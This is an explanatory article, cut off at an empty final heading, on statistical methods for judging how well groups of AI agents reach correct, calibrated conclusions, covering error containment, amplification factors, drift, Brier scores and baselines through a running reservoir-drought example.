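# Statistical methods for judging how well groups of AI agents handle truth and error

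## What group-level epistemic quality is and why it is hard to measure

Group-level epistemic quality is how well a group as a whole reaches true, well-supported and well-calibrated conclusions and corrects its errors. Conclusions are well calibrated when the group's confidence in them matches how often they prove right. Psychologists and philosophers have long asked how well juries, committees and scientific communities do this. AI developers now face the same question because they build systems in which several agents work on one task and the user sees only the result.

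### Agents, groups and a running example

An AI agent here is a large language model (a program that generates text) running in a loop. It reads what it has so far, chooses an action such as opening a file or sending a message, reads the result and continues. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls a system single-agent when one model instance does all of this in a single sequence, even if it uses tools or reviews its own work. In a multi-agent system, several instances communicate through messages, shared memory or a coordinator.

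Anthropic's manual page *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes one such arrangement. A lead agent starts the others and divides the work. Each agent has its own context window, the text a model can take into account when it writes, so an agent does not automatically see what another has read. Each agent receives messages in its own mailbox file, and the team shares a task list. At the end, the lead combines the findings into one output. An error can therefore start in one agent's context, pass to another by message, enter a shared record and reach the output, or it can stop at any point along the way.

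Suppose five agents have to answer whether a town's reservoir can supply it through a 90-day drought. The reservoir holds 5.4 million cubic metres and the town uses 50,000 a day, so the water lasts 108 days and the right answer is yes. But Agent 3 has a faulty copy of the water company's report that lists daily use as 65,000 cubic metres. With that figure, the water lasts only 83 days and the answer becomes no. The correct report is in a shared folder that any agent can open. Agent 1 is the lead and writes the final answer.

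After agent 3 shares its figure, the other agents may adopt, ignore or correct it. These outcomes can also be mixed. Agent 4 might find the correct figure and post it in a message that agent 1 never opens, or agent 1 might answer yes while the wrong figure remains in a footnote. If researchers altered agent 3's copy on purpose, the figure is a planted error, a known mistake that they insert into a run to track its spread. A run is one attempt by a group at a task, from first prompt to final output.

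### Why accurate members do not guarantee an accurate group

A group-level property belongs to the whole group, and testing its members one at a time does not reveal it. Each of the five agents might answer the reservoir question correctly 95 times in 100 when working alone from the right report. That accuracy rate does not show how agents 2, 4 and 5 will respond when a message with the figure 65,000 arrives.

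In one well-known case, members' accuracy does determine the group's accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* recounts the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 proof that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided its members judge independently and each is more than 50% likely to be right. Five independent members who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 94% of the time. Without independence, this gain can vanish. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

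Agents that run on the same model are unlikely to make independent judgements. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work on a computer game at the same time gave their branches of the code the same name. Communication makes agents' judgements even less independent, because an agent that has read another agent's figure no longer judges it separately.

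The clearest evidence that a group's accuracy can differ from its members' accuracy comes from the hidden profile, a task that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. The facts that all members share favour a wrong option, and each member also holds a fact that nobody else has. Members must pool their facts to identify the right option. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gave four agents a choice of three places to go. Only one agent knew that the river stood just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. An agent needs both facts to rule out West City.

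On three tasks of this kind, agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after it. When every agent had all the facts from the start, they chose correctly 73.3% of the time. Human groups improved from 12.5% to 38.5% with discussion, and reached 60.4% when everyone had full information. Across a larger set of 65 tasks and 15 models, groups with dispersed facts were correct 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were correct 80.7% of the time. A model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict the accuracy of groups of that model. Human groups show a similar weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which they spent far more of their discussion on common information than on unique information.

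Newer models have narrowed the gap between groups and lone agents in one case. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model in which groups of four agents chose between two options. Groups of its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, less often than the 50% expected from random guessing. A lone agent with all the facts scored near 100%, so solo tests would have shown almost no difference between these models.

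A group's performance also depends on how it is organised. Kim and colleagues held tools, prompts and computing budgets constant and varied only the model and the form of coordination. Compared with a single agent, groups with a central coordinator performed 80.8% better in financial analysis, while groups whose agents worked separately performed 70.0% worse on a planning task.

### What it means for a group to know or to err

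Suppose four of the five agents end the run with the correct figure, but agent 1 writes 65,000 into the answer. Philosophers disagree about whether the group has erred in such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summativists hold that a group believes something when all or almost all of its members do, which would make this group right. Margaret Gilbert ties group belief to a joint commitment to believe something "as a body", whatever the members think privately. Jennifer Lackey requires that a significant share of the members who matter for the group's decisions hold the belief, and that their reasons fit together.

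A study of agents does not have to resolve this dispute, but it must define what counts as an error. To a user who sees only the output, the reservoir group erred, but an engineer who wants to repair the group needs to know that four agents had the right figure.

Alvin Goldman's account of group justification is the closest to what statistics can measure. He holds that a group belief is justified when a reliable process produces it from members' justified beliefs. Reliability is how often a process yields truth, which we can estimate from repeated runs. The approach also does not require deciding whether software has beliefs. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals related to knowledge without sustained human input and shapes the information around it. This definition relies only on what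 the agent does, and "belief" can likewise mean the answer an agent gives when asked.

In philosophy of science, *The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) argues that rational individuals may form irrational groups and that irrational individuals may form rational ones. *The Independence Thesis in Practice* (Rich and Liu, 2024) urges scepticism about real-world cases of irrational individuals forming a rational group. This scepticism does not extend to rational agents forming an irrational group, which is the possibility that concerns builders of agent systems.

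Several properties are candidates for measurement.

| Property | What it concerns | In the reservoir example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Accuracy | How often the final output is true | Agent 1 answers yes |
| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the frequency of being right | Of the answers that carry "90% sure", about 90% are right |
| Error containment | How many of the errors present in the group stay out of its final output | The figure 65,000 does not reach the answer |
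| Drift | A systematic change in beliefs or behaviour during a run that new evidence does not justify | More agents settle on 65,000, although nobody has found a further source for it |
| Use of dispersed information | Whether the group combines facts that different members hold | One agent knows the capacity, another the daily use, and the answer rests on both |

A group can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the agents ignored every message, agent 3's error would never spread, but neither would any fact that only one agent had. Anthropic observes that relying on an unreliable source and dismissing a lone dissenter need opposite remedies, so making agents more sceptical in general fixes the first problem and worsens the second. Measuring agreement can't replace these measures. Das and Roy (2026) point out in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* that a group can converge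 on a wrong answer even when one member started with the right one.

Marchal and colleagues write that "quantifying collective epistemic health is an open problem". They are referring to the whole body of knowledge that people and agents share, where harm such as the loss of human skills may take years to appear. Studying how five agents answer a question with a known answer is a much smaller task, but it still requires some statistics.

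### Basic statistical terms

The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, stated before anyone analyses the data. For the reservoir group, it might be the share of runs in which the planted figure changes the final answer from yes to no, for a given model, set of prompts and range of questions. The share of runs in which the figure appears anywhere in the final text is a different estimand and is probably larger.

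Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, using a random-number generator that starts from a number called the seed. Runs with different seeds can turn out differently even when the prompts are identical. Fixing the seed does not remove all variation, because messages may arrive in a different order and hardware may round numbers differently. Seed variance is the difference in outcomes between runs of the same group on the same task caused by randomness in sampling, timing or hardware.

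Variance is the average squared distance of results from their mean, so it measures how widely they scatter. If an outcome is coded 1 for failure and 0 for no failure, and failure has probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose researchers run the reservoir group 200 times and the wrong figure decides the answer in 6 runs. The estimated failure rate is 3%, and the variance is 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. Another 200 runs would probably give a different number of failures. The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically move from one such study to the next. For independent runs, it is the square root of the variance divided by the number of runs, which is about 1.2 percentage points here. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

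The simplest 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives roughly 0.6% to 5.4%. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simple formula assumes independent observations, but observations from the five agents in one run are not independent, because the agents have read each other's messages. The formula is also misleading when no failures are observed, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width, even though the true rate is still uncertain.

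### Rare failures, written evidence and diverging runs

Zero failures is a realistic result. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents act as judges in 120 real US Supreme Court cases. The researchers misstated one procedural fact in one side's argument but left the case record correct, so the judge could check it. Across eight models, only 2.9% of rulings repeated the false fact as true. The judge is in a similar position to agent 1, which reads agent 3's figure and can check it against the correct report, although the researchers wrote the judge's material in advance instead of having a live group produce it.

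If the reservoir group failed at the same rate, there would be a 41% chance of seeing no failures in 30 runs. A hundred runs would produce about three failures, too few to tell whether a new prompt had halved the rate. A company that ran the group 10,000 times could still expect about 290 wrong answers. Other failures are common enough to detect in small studies. In the same benchmark, agents deciding on scientific papers followed a majority of vague, generic reviews against the paper's real outcome in 20% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

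To count failures, someone has to interpret text. Xie and colleagues sorted rulings by whether they adopted the false fact, corrected it, stated the truth without comment or did not mention the point. In the reservoir example, agent 2 might write "using 65,000 for now, needs checking". One reader will count this as adoption and another as doubt. If agent 1's answer gives no figure for daily use, a reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether agent 1 rejected the error or never noticed it.

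The source of a mistake can be equally unclear. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the material that an agent has or cites. Agent 3 makes a factuality error when it accurately reports its faulty copy. If agent 5 attributes 65,000 to the report in the shared folder, which gives 50,000, it makes a faithfulness error. It is even harder to tell why an agent changed its answer. Das and Roy note that an agent may switch because a colleague offered better evidence or because the colleague had higher status, and the visible result is the same.

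Runs that start alike also tend to end differently. In one run, agent 4 opens the shared report before it reads agent 3's message, and the error spreads no further. In another, agent 4 reads the message first and repeats the wrong figure, so agent 5 sees two agents in agreement. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how a single unsupported claim can become a false consensus in this way as more agents repeat and endorse it. Economists call a similar process an information cascade, in which people follow the choices of those before them and never reveal their private information.

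*From Spark to Fire* treats false consensus as a stable state that a group locks into, rather than a passing fluctuation. An average over runs can hide such a state. If an average of 2.5 out of five agents have the wrong figure, the group could be split in every run, or it could end unanimously right in half the runs and unanimously wrong in the other half.

How much chance matters seems to depend on group size. In a 2026 study by Ariel Flint, Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which Quadir summarised for City St George's, University of London, pairs of agents had to pick the same word from a small pool without seeing the wider population. Small populations settled on a word unpredictably, while large ones converged on the same word almost every time. Populations sometimes settled on the word their members individually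 disfavoured. The task had no true answer, so the result is about conventions and only indirectly about error.

Researchers can predict some of this from single agents if they test how an agent responds to its peers, not only how accurately it answers alone. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes describing a social situation to one agent in a prompt, repeating the question until the distribution of answers is clear, and using that distribution to compute how a cascade will spread through a network. For the reservoir group, this would mean asking agent 5 many times what it concludes when one, two or three colleagues report 65,000. It is uncertain whether such a forecast holds for a group as small as five, since the size at which outcomes became nearly certain in the word-matching study ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the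 model and the words.

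## Defining error containment, drift and group calibration as quantities

A claim such as "this group contains errors well" becomes measurable once researchers specify which tasks it covers, which event they count, when they count it, and what they compare the result with. Each choice can change the answer for the same group.

### Four choices behind an estimand

For the reservoir group, the population of tasks might be drought questions about many towns, with one agent in five holding a faulty report. If most of the reservoirs are so large that the wrong figure still leads to the right answer, the group will look safer than it would on close cases like the 108-day one.

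The event counted as a failure could be a wrong final answer or any appearance of the wrong figure in the text. The time of measurement matters because a group's answer can change. If agent 4 posts the correct figure after 12 minutes, a researcher who records the group's view after 10 minutes counts a failure, and one who waits 15 minutes does not. The result also depends on the comparison, since a failure rate of 3% is good if single agents with the same files fail 10% of the time, but bad if they fail 1% of the time.

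| Quantity | Tasks | Event | Moment | Comparison |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Containment rate | Questions on which an agent holds a known error | The error stays out of the output | End of the run | All errors present in the group |
| Error amplification factor | Questions with a known answer | The final answer is wrong | End of the run | A single agent on the same questions |
| Drift | Questions that agents discuss over several rounds | Confidence moves further than new evidence supports | Each round, against the start | A reader who has the same evidence but not the discussion |
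| Group calibration | Questions with a known answer | The answer is right | When the group states its confidence | The confidence it states |

### Containment and amplification

The containment rate is the share of errors present in a group that do not reach its final output. In the 200 runs described earlier, agent 3 always had the faulty report, and the wrong figure decided the answer in 6 of them. The group therefore contained 194 of 200 errors, a containment rate of 97%.

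The containment rate depends on how "present" and "reach the output" are defined. Suppose agent 3 shares its figure in only 60 of the 200 runs, because in the others it checks the shared folder first. If an error counts as present only once agent 3 has sent it in a message, the group stopped 54 of 60 errors, or 90%. The 90% measures only how agent 3's colleagues respond, while the 97% also includes agent 3's own checking. If the figure also appears in a footnote in 24 further runs, and footnotes count as output, it reaches the output 30 times and containment across all 200 runs falls to 85%.

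A high containment rate can go with a poor record. Suppose each task gives rise to at most one error inside the group. Then

output error rate = internal error rate × (1 − containment rate).

Choosing between groups by containment rate can favor the one that gives more wrong answers. A careful group that makes errors on 2 tasks in 100 and stops neither has a containment rate of 0%, and its output is wrong 2% of the time. A careless group that makes errors on 40 tasks in 100 and stops 36 of them has a containment rate of 90%, but its output is wrong 4% of the time.

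The error amplification factor avoids this problem by dividing the group's error rate by that of a single agent on the same tasks. If a single agent errs on 4% of tasks, the careful group scores 0.5 and the careless one 1.0. But the careless group depends heavily on its checks, so it could do much worse on tasks where checking is hard, and the factor does not show this.

A factor of 1.0 can also hide new failures that offset repairs. If a single agent fails on 10 tasks in 100, and the group repairs 8 of those but fails on 8 others, the factor is still 1.0. A factor of 2 could mean that the failure rate rose from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. The choice of baseline matters too, because a vote among agents that never communicate may be harder to beat than a single agent.

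The factor also has a maximum of 1 divided by the single agent's error rate, because a group can fail on at most all of its tasks. If single agents fail half the time, the maximum is 2.

### How a factor of 17.2 came to look like an error rate

Kim and colleagues produced the best-known figures for error amplification. Their study first appeared in December 2025 with 180 configurations, and a 2026 revision extended it to 260. Each configuration combines a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with one of six sets of test tasks and one of five architectures:

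- A single agent works alone.
- Independent agents work in parallel without messages, and a final step merges their results.
- In a centralised group, an orchestrator delegates work to the other agents and combines what they return.
- In a decentralised group, the agents debate with one another directly.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

The first version defined error amplification as the group's failure probability divided by the single agent's. It reported 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised groups, 5.1 for hybrid groups and 4.4 for centralised ones.

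These numbers cannot be ratios of failure rates. Single agents in the study succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average, so they failed on 53.4%, and even a group that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87.

The revision relabels 17.2 and 4.4 as trace-level factors, which reflect extra work inferred from the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in run logs. The separate task-level factor, which compares how often groups and single agents fail, is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing the average failure rates gives similar or smaller values. The study's factual error rates also differ from these values.

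| Quantity | Independent agents | Centralised groups |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Trace-level factor, from tokens | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Average failure rate divided by the single agent's | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Factual error rate divided by the single agent's | 1.05 | about 0.77, averaged over all groups with some form of checking |

By the last measure, groups whose agents check one another's work make fewer factual errors than a single agent, although their trace-level factors range from 4.4 to 7.8. The study reports an estimate of 17.2, with a 95% interval of 14.3 to 20.1, but a narrow interval does not prevent readers from misunderstanding which quantity was estimated.

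Averages over tasks also hide large differences. On financial analysis, centralised groups failed 36.9% of the time and single agents 65.1%, a ratio of 0.57. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, centralised groups failed 71.8% of the time and single agents 43.2%, a ratio of 1.66.

The revision also weakened the claim that error amplification does more damage on tasks with many tools. In the first version's statistical model, the coefficient for this effect was −0.097 (p = 0.007). With six sets of tasks, it was 0.022 and indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.33). The researchers applied the same trace-level factor to every task for a given architecture, so they could not have used it to test directly whether errors spread further on some tasks than on others.

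Kim and colleagues gave a third definition on Google's research blog in January 2026, describing error amplification as "the rate at which a mistake by one agent propagates to the final result". Such a rate is the complement of containment and cannot exceed 100%, yet they report values of 17.2 and 4.4. Their explanation that errors "cascaded unchecked" among independent agents does not fit the set-up either, because those agents exchange no messages. An error cannot spread from one agent to another and can only survive the step that merges their answers.

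Readers then took the large figures at face value. InfoQ (2026) told software developers that independent agents can amplify errors up to about 17 times "when mistakes propagate unchecked". In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) repeat both 17 and 4.4 as factors by which groups amplify errors, and use them to argue for checking agents' actions before they take effect. They wrongly credit the figures to Cemri and colleagues' catalogue of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, and they cite the Google work separately for its results on performance.

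Other factors with similar names are also hard to compare. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* reports a "hallucination amplification factor" of 1.34 for a six-agent group, which fell to 1.08 when the system checked claims and isolated unreliable agents. That study counts unsupported claims, so its 1.34 cannot be compared directly with a factor of 17.2 to judge how much safer one group is than another.

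### Separating drift from other kinds of change

Drift here means systematic change that new evidence does not justify, but researchers also use the word in other senses. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, applies it to differences between repeated runs of one prompt. At temperature 0, which should remove most randomness, GPT-4o mini produced about seven distinct texts per 30 runs, or 24%. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model run locally, was 9%. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text.

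This is random variation, because no run is trending in any direction. Nicholson also cites Rath's (2026) definition of agent drift as the progressive degradation of an agent's behaviour, which is closer to the meaning used here.

To turn drift into a number, a researcher needs to know how far the evidence alone should have moved the group. One way is to take fresh agents, give them only the documents that the group has found so far, and ask for their confidence. Let *g*ₜ be the group's average confidence in "yes" after round *t*, and *r*ₜ the fresh agents' average confidence. Drift by round *t* is then the average over many runs of

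(*g*ₜ − *r*ₜ) − (*g*₀ − *r*₀).

Suppose the reservoir group and the fresh agents both start at 90%. After five rounds of discussion the group is at 40%, but nobody has found a new document and the fresh agents are still at 90%, so drift is −50 percentage points. Now suppose the group drops to 40% because agent 2 has found a genuine notice that a fifth of the water has leaked away, leaving enough for only 86 days. The fresh agents see the notice too and also drop to 40%. Drift is now zero because the change was justified.

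Averaging over runs separates drift from chance. A group may fall from 90% to 70% in one run because of an unlucky choice of words, but the average stays the same if other runs rise by as much. The same would happen if half the groups moved firmly towards the truth and half firmly away from it, so researchers should also report the spread of the runs.

Agents can converge with or without drifting. Suppose four agents are 90% confident in "yes" and one is 10% confident, so their average is 74%. If all five settle on 74%, they have converged without moving the group's average. If they all settle on 10% instead and the evidence is unchanged, they have also drifted by −64 points.

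Fresh agents are an imperfect standard because they share the blind spots of the model they run on. In the reservoir example, a researcher can instead calculate what the documents imply. Messages are harder to classify as evidence. Agent 3's statement that the town uses 65,000 cubic metres a day is some evidence, because agent 3 has read a report, but agent 5 adds none by repeating it without checking. A reasonable rule is to show the fresh agents the original message but not the repetitions. The researcher has to fix this rule before looking at the results.

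### Measuring drift by distance

Comparing texts automatically takes less effort than determining what the evidence supports. The simplest methods compare words. Jaccard similarity, which Nicholson uses, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that occur in either. "The reservoir lasts 108 days" and "The reservoir lasts 83 days" share four words out of six and score 0.67. "The reservoir lasts 108 days" and "Supplies should hold for 108 days" share two out of nine and score 0.22. By this measure, the harmless paraphrase is a much larger change than the change in the answer. Nicholson acknowledges that word-based measures count paraphrases as drift and can miss changes in meaning.

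Embeddings are an attempt to do better. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* defines an agent's reasoning drift in round *t* as the distance between its output in that round and its output in the round before:

*D*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ = *d*(*y*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾, *y*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾),

where *y* is the output of agent *i* and *d* is the distance. If *D* shrinks towards zero, the agent's reasoning has settled.

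This measure falls to 0 even when a group has settled firmly on a falsehood. Suppose the distance works perfectly, so that it is 1 when an agent changes its figure for daily use and 0 when it does not, however the agent phrases its message. In one reservoir group, agent 3 persuades two colleagues to adopt its wrong figure in round 1 and the other two in round 2. The average distance is 0.4 in both rounds and 0 afterward. The group then looks entirely stable, although all five agents are wrong.

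In another group, three agents hold the wrong figure until round 5, when agent 4 opens the shared report and all three switch to the correct one. The average distance is 0 for four rounds and then jumps to 0.6. At the end of round 5, this group has the higher "drift" even though it has just corrected itself.

The paper acknowledges that drift can be low even when agents converge on incorrect shared beliefs. The measure also misses slow change, because an agent can move a long way through twenty small steps in one direction, none of which stands out. Comparing each output with the first one instead of the previous one would catch this, but the distance still wouldn't show whether the agent had moved towards the truth or away from it.

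Distance is still useful for finding the rounds in which something changed, so a person can read the messages around them. It counts as a measure of drift only when paired with a known answer or an independent reading of the evidence.

### Group calibration and the Brier score

Calibration compares a group's confidence with how often it is right, so the researcher must first decide how to measure the group's confidence. It could be the probability that the lead agent writes in the final answer, the average of the members' probabilities, or the share of members who vote for the answer. These measures can differ widely. If four out of five agents choose "yes", the vote share is 80%, even if each agent is only 60% sure.

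*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested vote share on five sets of questions and five patterns of communication. When agents answered school mathematics problems without communicating, vote share understated their accuracy. Agents that were wrong tended to give different wrong answers, so even a modest vote share suggested that an answer was right. When agents passed answers along a chain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, vote share overstated their accuracy. The two cases differ in both questions and communication, so the contrast does not prove that communication caused the overconfidence.

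Researchers often summarise such gaps with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. For raw vote share, Huang and colleagues found an average error of 18.04 percentage points across the five sets, and 25.23 on TruthfulQA. Fitting a curve that converts vote share into a probability cut the average to 8.16. The correction did not improve how well vote share ranked right answers above wrong ones, because it kept the scores in the same order.

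The Brier score covers both aspects. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all answers, where *p* is the stated confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, 0 is perfect, and a group that always states 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the reservoir group answers ten questions and states 90% confidence each time. If nine answers are right, the score is (9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. If only six are right, it is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, which is worse than stating 50% throughout. When the group always states the same confidence, and a share *f* of its answers are right, the score splits into two parts:

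Brier score = (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6, the parts are 0.09 and 0.24. The first is the penalty for miscalibration, which the group could remove by stating 60%. The second remains because the group gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence. The group could reduce it only by becoming more accurate or by stating lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A study should report calibration error alongside the Brier score because a group that states 60% for everything can be perfectly calibrated but of little help to someone deciding which answers to check.

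A group can be miscalibrated even when each of its members is calibrated. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, argues this for models that learn from overlapping data and whose probabilities are averaged by a coordinator. The experiments used conventional machine-learning classifiers for network intrusion and card fraud, not language-model agents. The paper's proof is doubtful because it requires a model's best report to differ from its calibrated belief. The two are the same, since a calibrated belief equals the probability of the outcome given that belief.

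An example with two agents shows that the general claim still holds. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely initially, and each agent reads an independent source that points to the right answer 80% of the time. An agent whose source points to "yes" states 80% for "yes" and is calibrated. When both sources point to "yes", the probability that "yes" is right is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. A lead agent that averages the two reports states 80%, so it is underconfident.

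If both agents read the same source, the second report adds no evidence and 80% is the correct confidence. A lead agent that treated the reports as independent would state 94% and be overconfident. The reports look the same whether or not the agents shared a source, so the lead cannot tell how confident to be without knowing where the agents got their information.

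## Comparison groups and tasks with a known answer

To measure the effect of interaction among agents, a study needs to compare the group with what the same agents would have done without interacting. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, imagine individuals who pull 100 kg on average and groups of four that pull 105 kg. Each group pulls more than the average individual but far less than the 400 kg total that four people would pull separately.

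Anthropic ran into the same problem when it asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Running on the Mythos Preview model, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the coordinated agents used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the separate ones. About half of the 266 flaws were also outside the core directories that the separate agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw.

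### Process loss and the potential of a group

Psychologists define a group's potential as what the same members would achieve without contact. Ivan Steiner's 1972 equation, which *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* reproduces, sets actual productivity equal to potential productivity minus process loss. Process loss is the productivity a group loses through poor coordination or low motivation. Later researchers added a term for process gains, because some groups exceed their potential.

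A group's potential depends on the kind of task. In an additive task, such as pulling a weight, the potential is the sum of the members' efforts. In a conjunctive task, such as climbing on one rope, it is the performance of the weakest member. In a disjunctive task, the group must choose one member's proposal, so its potential is the performance of the best member. The reservoir question is disjunctive because one agent with the right answer is enough if the others accept it.

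Groups often reject a correct proposal. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study of three-man US Air Force crews. When the pilot had solved a problem before discussion, one crew in ten failed to adopt his solution. When the gunner, who had the lowest status, had solved it, a third of crews failed to do so.

Researchers use nominal groups to measure a group's potential. In brainstorming experiments, members of a nominal group sit in separate rooms and write down ideas, and the experimenter merges the lists and deletes duplicates. Groups whose members talk to each other almost always produce fewer ideas, mainly because only one person can speak at a time. Agents can write at the same time, so this loss may not apply to them.

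### Predicting a group's answer from its members' answers

*Group decision and social interaction* (Davis, 1973) turned the idea of potential into testable predictions. A social decision scheme is a hypothesis about how a group combines its members' initial preferences. For every possible initial split, it gives the probability that the group ends with each answer.

Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 60% of the time. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 34.6%. The table gives the probability of each split between right and wrong answers, followed by the group's chance of being right under four schemes.

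| Members right at the start | Probability of this split | One right member suffices | Two right members suffice | Majority decides | Chance equals share of members |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
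| **Group right overall** | | **99.0%** | **91.3%** | **68.3%** | **60.0%** |

If real groups are right 65% of the time, they do 5 points better than one agent, 3 points worse than a majority vote and 34 points worse than groups in which one correct member always persuades the rest. Whether the study reports a gain or a loss therefore depends on which baseline it uses.

The overall rate is also weak evidence of how the group reached its decisions. Groups in which two members start with the right answer are more informative, because they should end up right 100%, 0% or 40% of the time, depending on the scheme. To make this comparison, researchers have to record each agent's answer before it reads any messages.

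### Baselines for groups of agents

Five baselines are common in research on AI agents, and each leaves something different in the comparison.

| Baseline | In the reservoir example | What can explain a difference from the group |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One agent | One agent answers once | Contact, several attempts and extra computing |
| One agent with the whole budget | One agent may use as many tokens as all five | Contact, several attempts and division of work |
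| Best member | The agent that does best alone | How well the group uses its ablest member |
| Nominal group with majority vote | Five agents answer separately and a program counts the votes | Contact and the computing that discussion requires |
| Reflection | Five agents reconsider as often as the group does, without seeing peers | Contact |

A single answer from one agent is the easiest baseline for a group to beat. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies, five of which compared groups with both a single answer and several independent answers combined. Groups beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these gains disappeared against the combined answers. Only 15 of the 53 were larger than chance would readily explain, so noise also contributed to the apparent gains. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these proportions do not describe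 the literature as a whole.

In one of the nine studies, single agents were right 67.0% of the time on average, and groups of five that debated were right 71.5%. A majority vote over the five answers that the debaters gave before reading each other's was right 74.7%. The vote uses fewer resources than the debate because it stops after the first round. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi concludes from such cases that a baseline can rule out a gain from discussion if it does at least as well as the group with no more resources, but that showing a gain requires a baseline that uses at least as many resources as the group.

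Equal token budgets are hard to arrange. Five agents that debate for three rounds write 15 answers, but they also use tokens to read one another's messages. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, such a debate used 19,571 tokens, as many as about 22 separate answers. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, match the number of thinking tokens they request because they found counts of actual use unreliable. When they raised the request to Gemini 2.5 Flash from 100 tokens to 10,000, one count of tokens used rose only from 89 to 1,267. The lone agent's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 33.3% to 54.7%, and it made nearly all of that gain by a request of 1,000. A lone agent with a very small budget is therefore a weak baseline.

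The best-member baseline comes from research on human teams, which distinguishes weak synergy (the group beats its average member) from strong synergy (it matches or beats its best one). *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1% for teams of four different models that discussed questions from five tests. These shortfalls are relative to a bound that counts a question as solved if at least one of the four models answers it correctly alone, not to any actual member. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this bound was 47.5%, the team scored 28% and the best single model scored 29%. The team was thus 41% below the bound but only about 3% below its best member. Lucky guesses also raise the bound, since at least one of four agents guessing independently among four options would be right 68% of the time.

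The same researchers found stronger evidence of loss when they asked teams to rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the Moon. Only one agent on each team knew the experts' reasoning. The teams' errors were 79% larger than that agent's, and still 82% larger when the researchers told the other agents who the expert was. Human teams usually match an expert they can identify. These agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models from 2024, so newer agents may defer to experts more readily.

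Researchers should pick a group's best member using different questions from those on which they compare that member with the group. If five equally able agents each have a 60% chance of being right on each of 50 questions, the highest of their five scores will average about 68%. A group that scored 65% would then seem to do worse than its best member, even though no member was better than the others.

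A nominal group also needs a rule for combining answers. Majority voting works for yes-or-no questions, but numerical answers need a different rule. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that the median, unlike the average, resists extreme judgements. If four agents report daily water use of 50,000 cubic metres and one reports 65,000, the median is 50,000 and the average is 53,000. A researcher who picks the rule after seeing the answers could choose one that makes the baseline stronger or weaker.

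### Correlated errors and the effective number of voters

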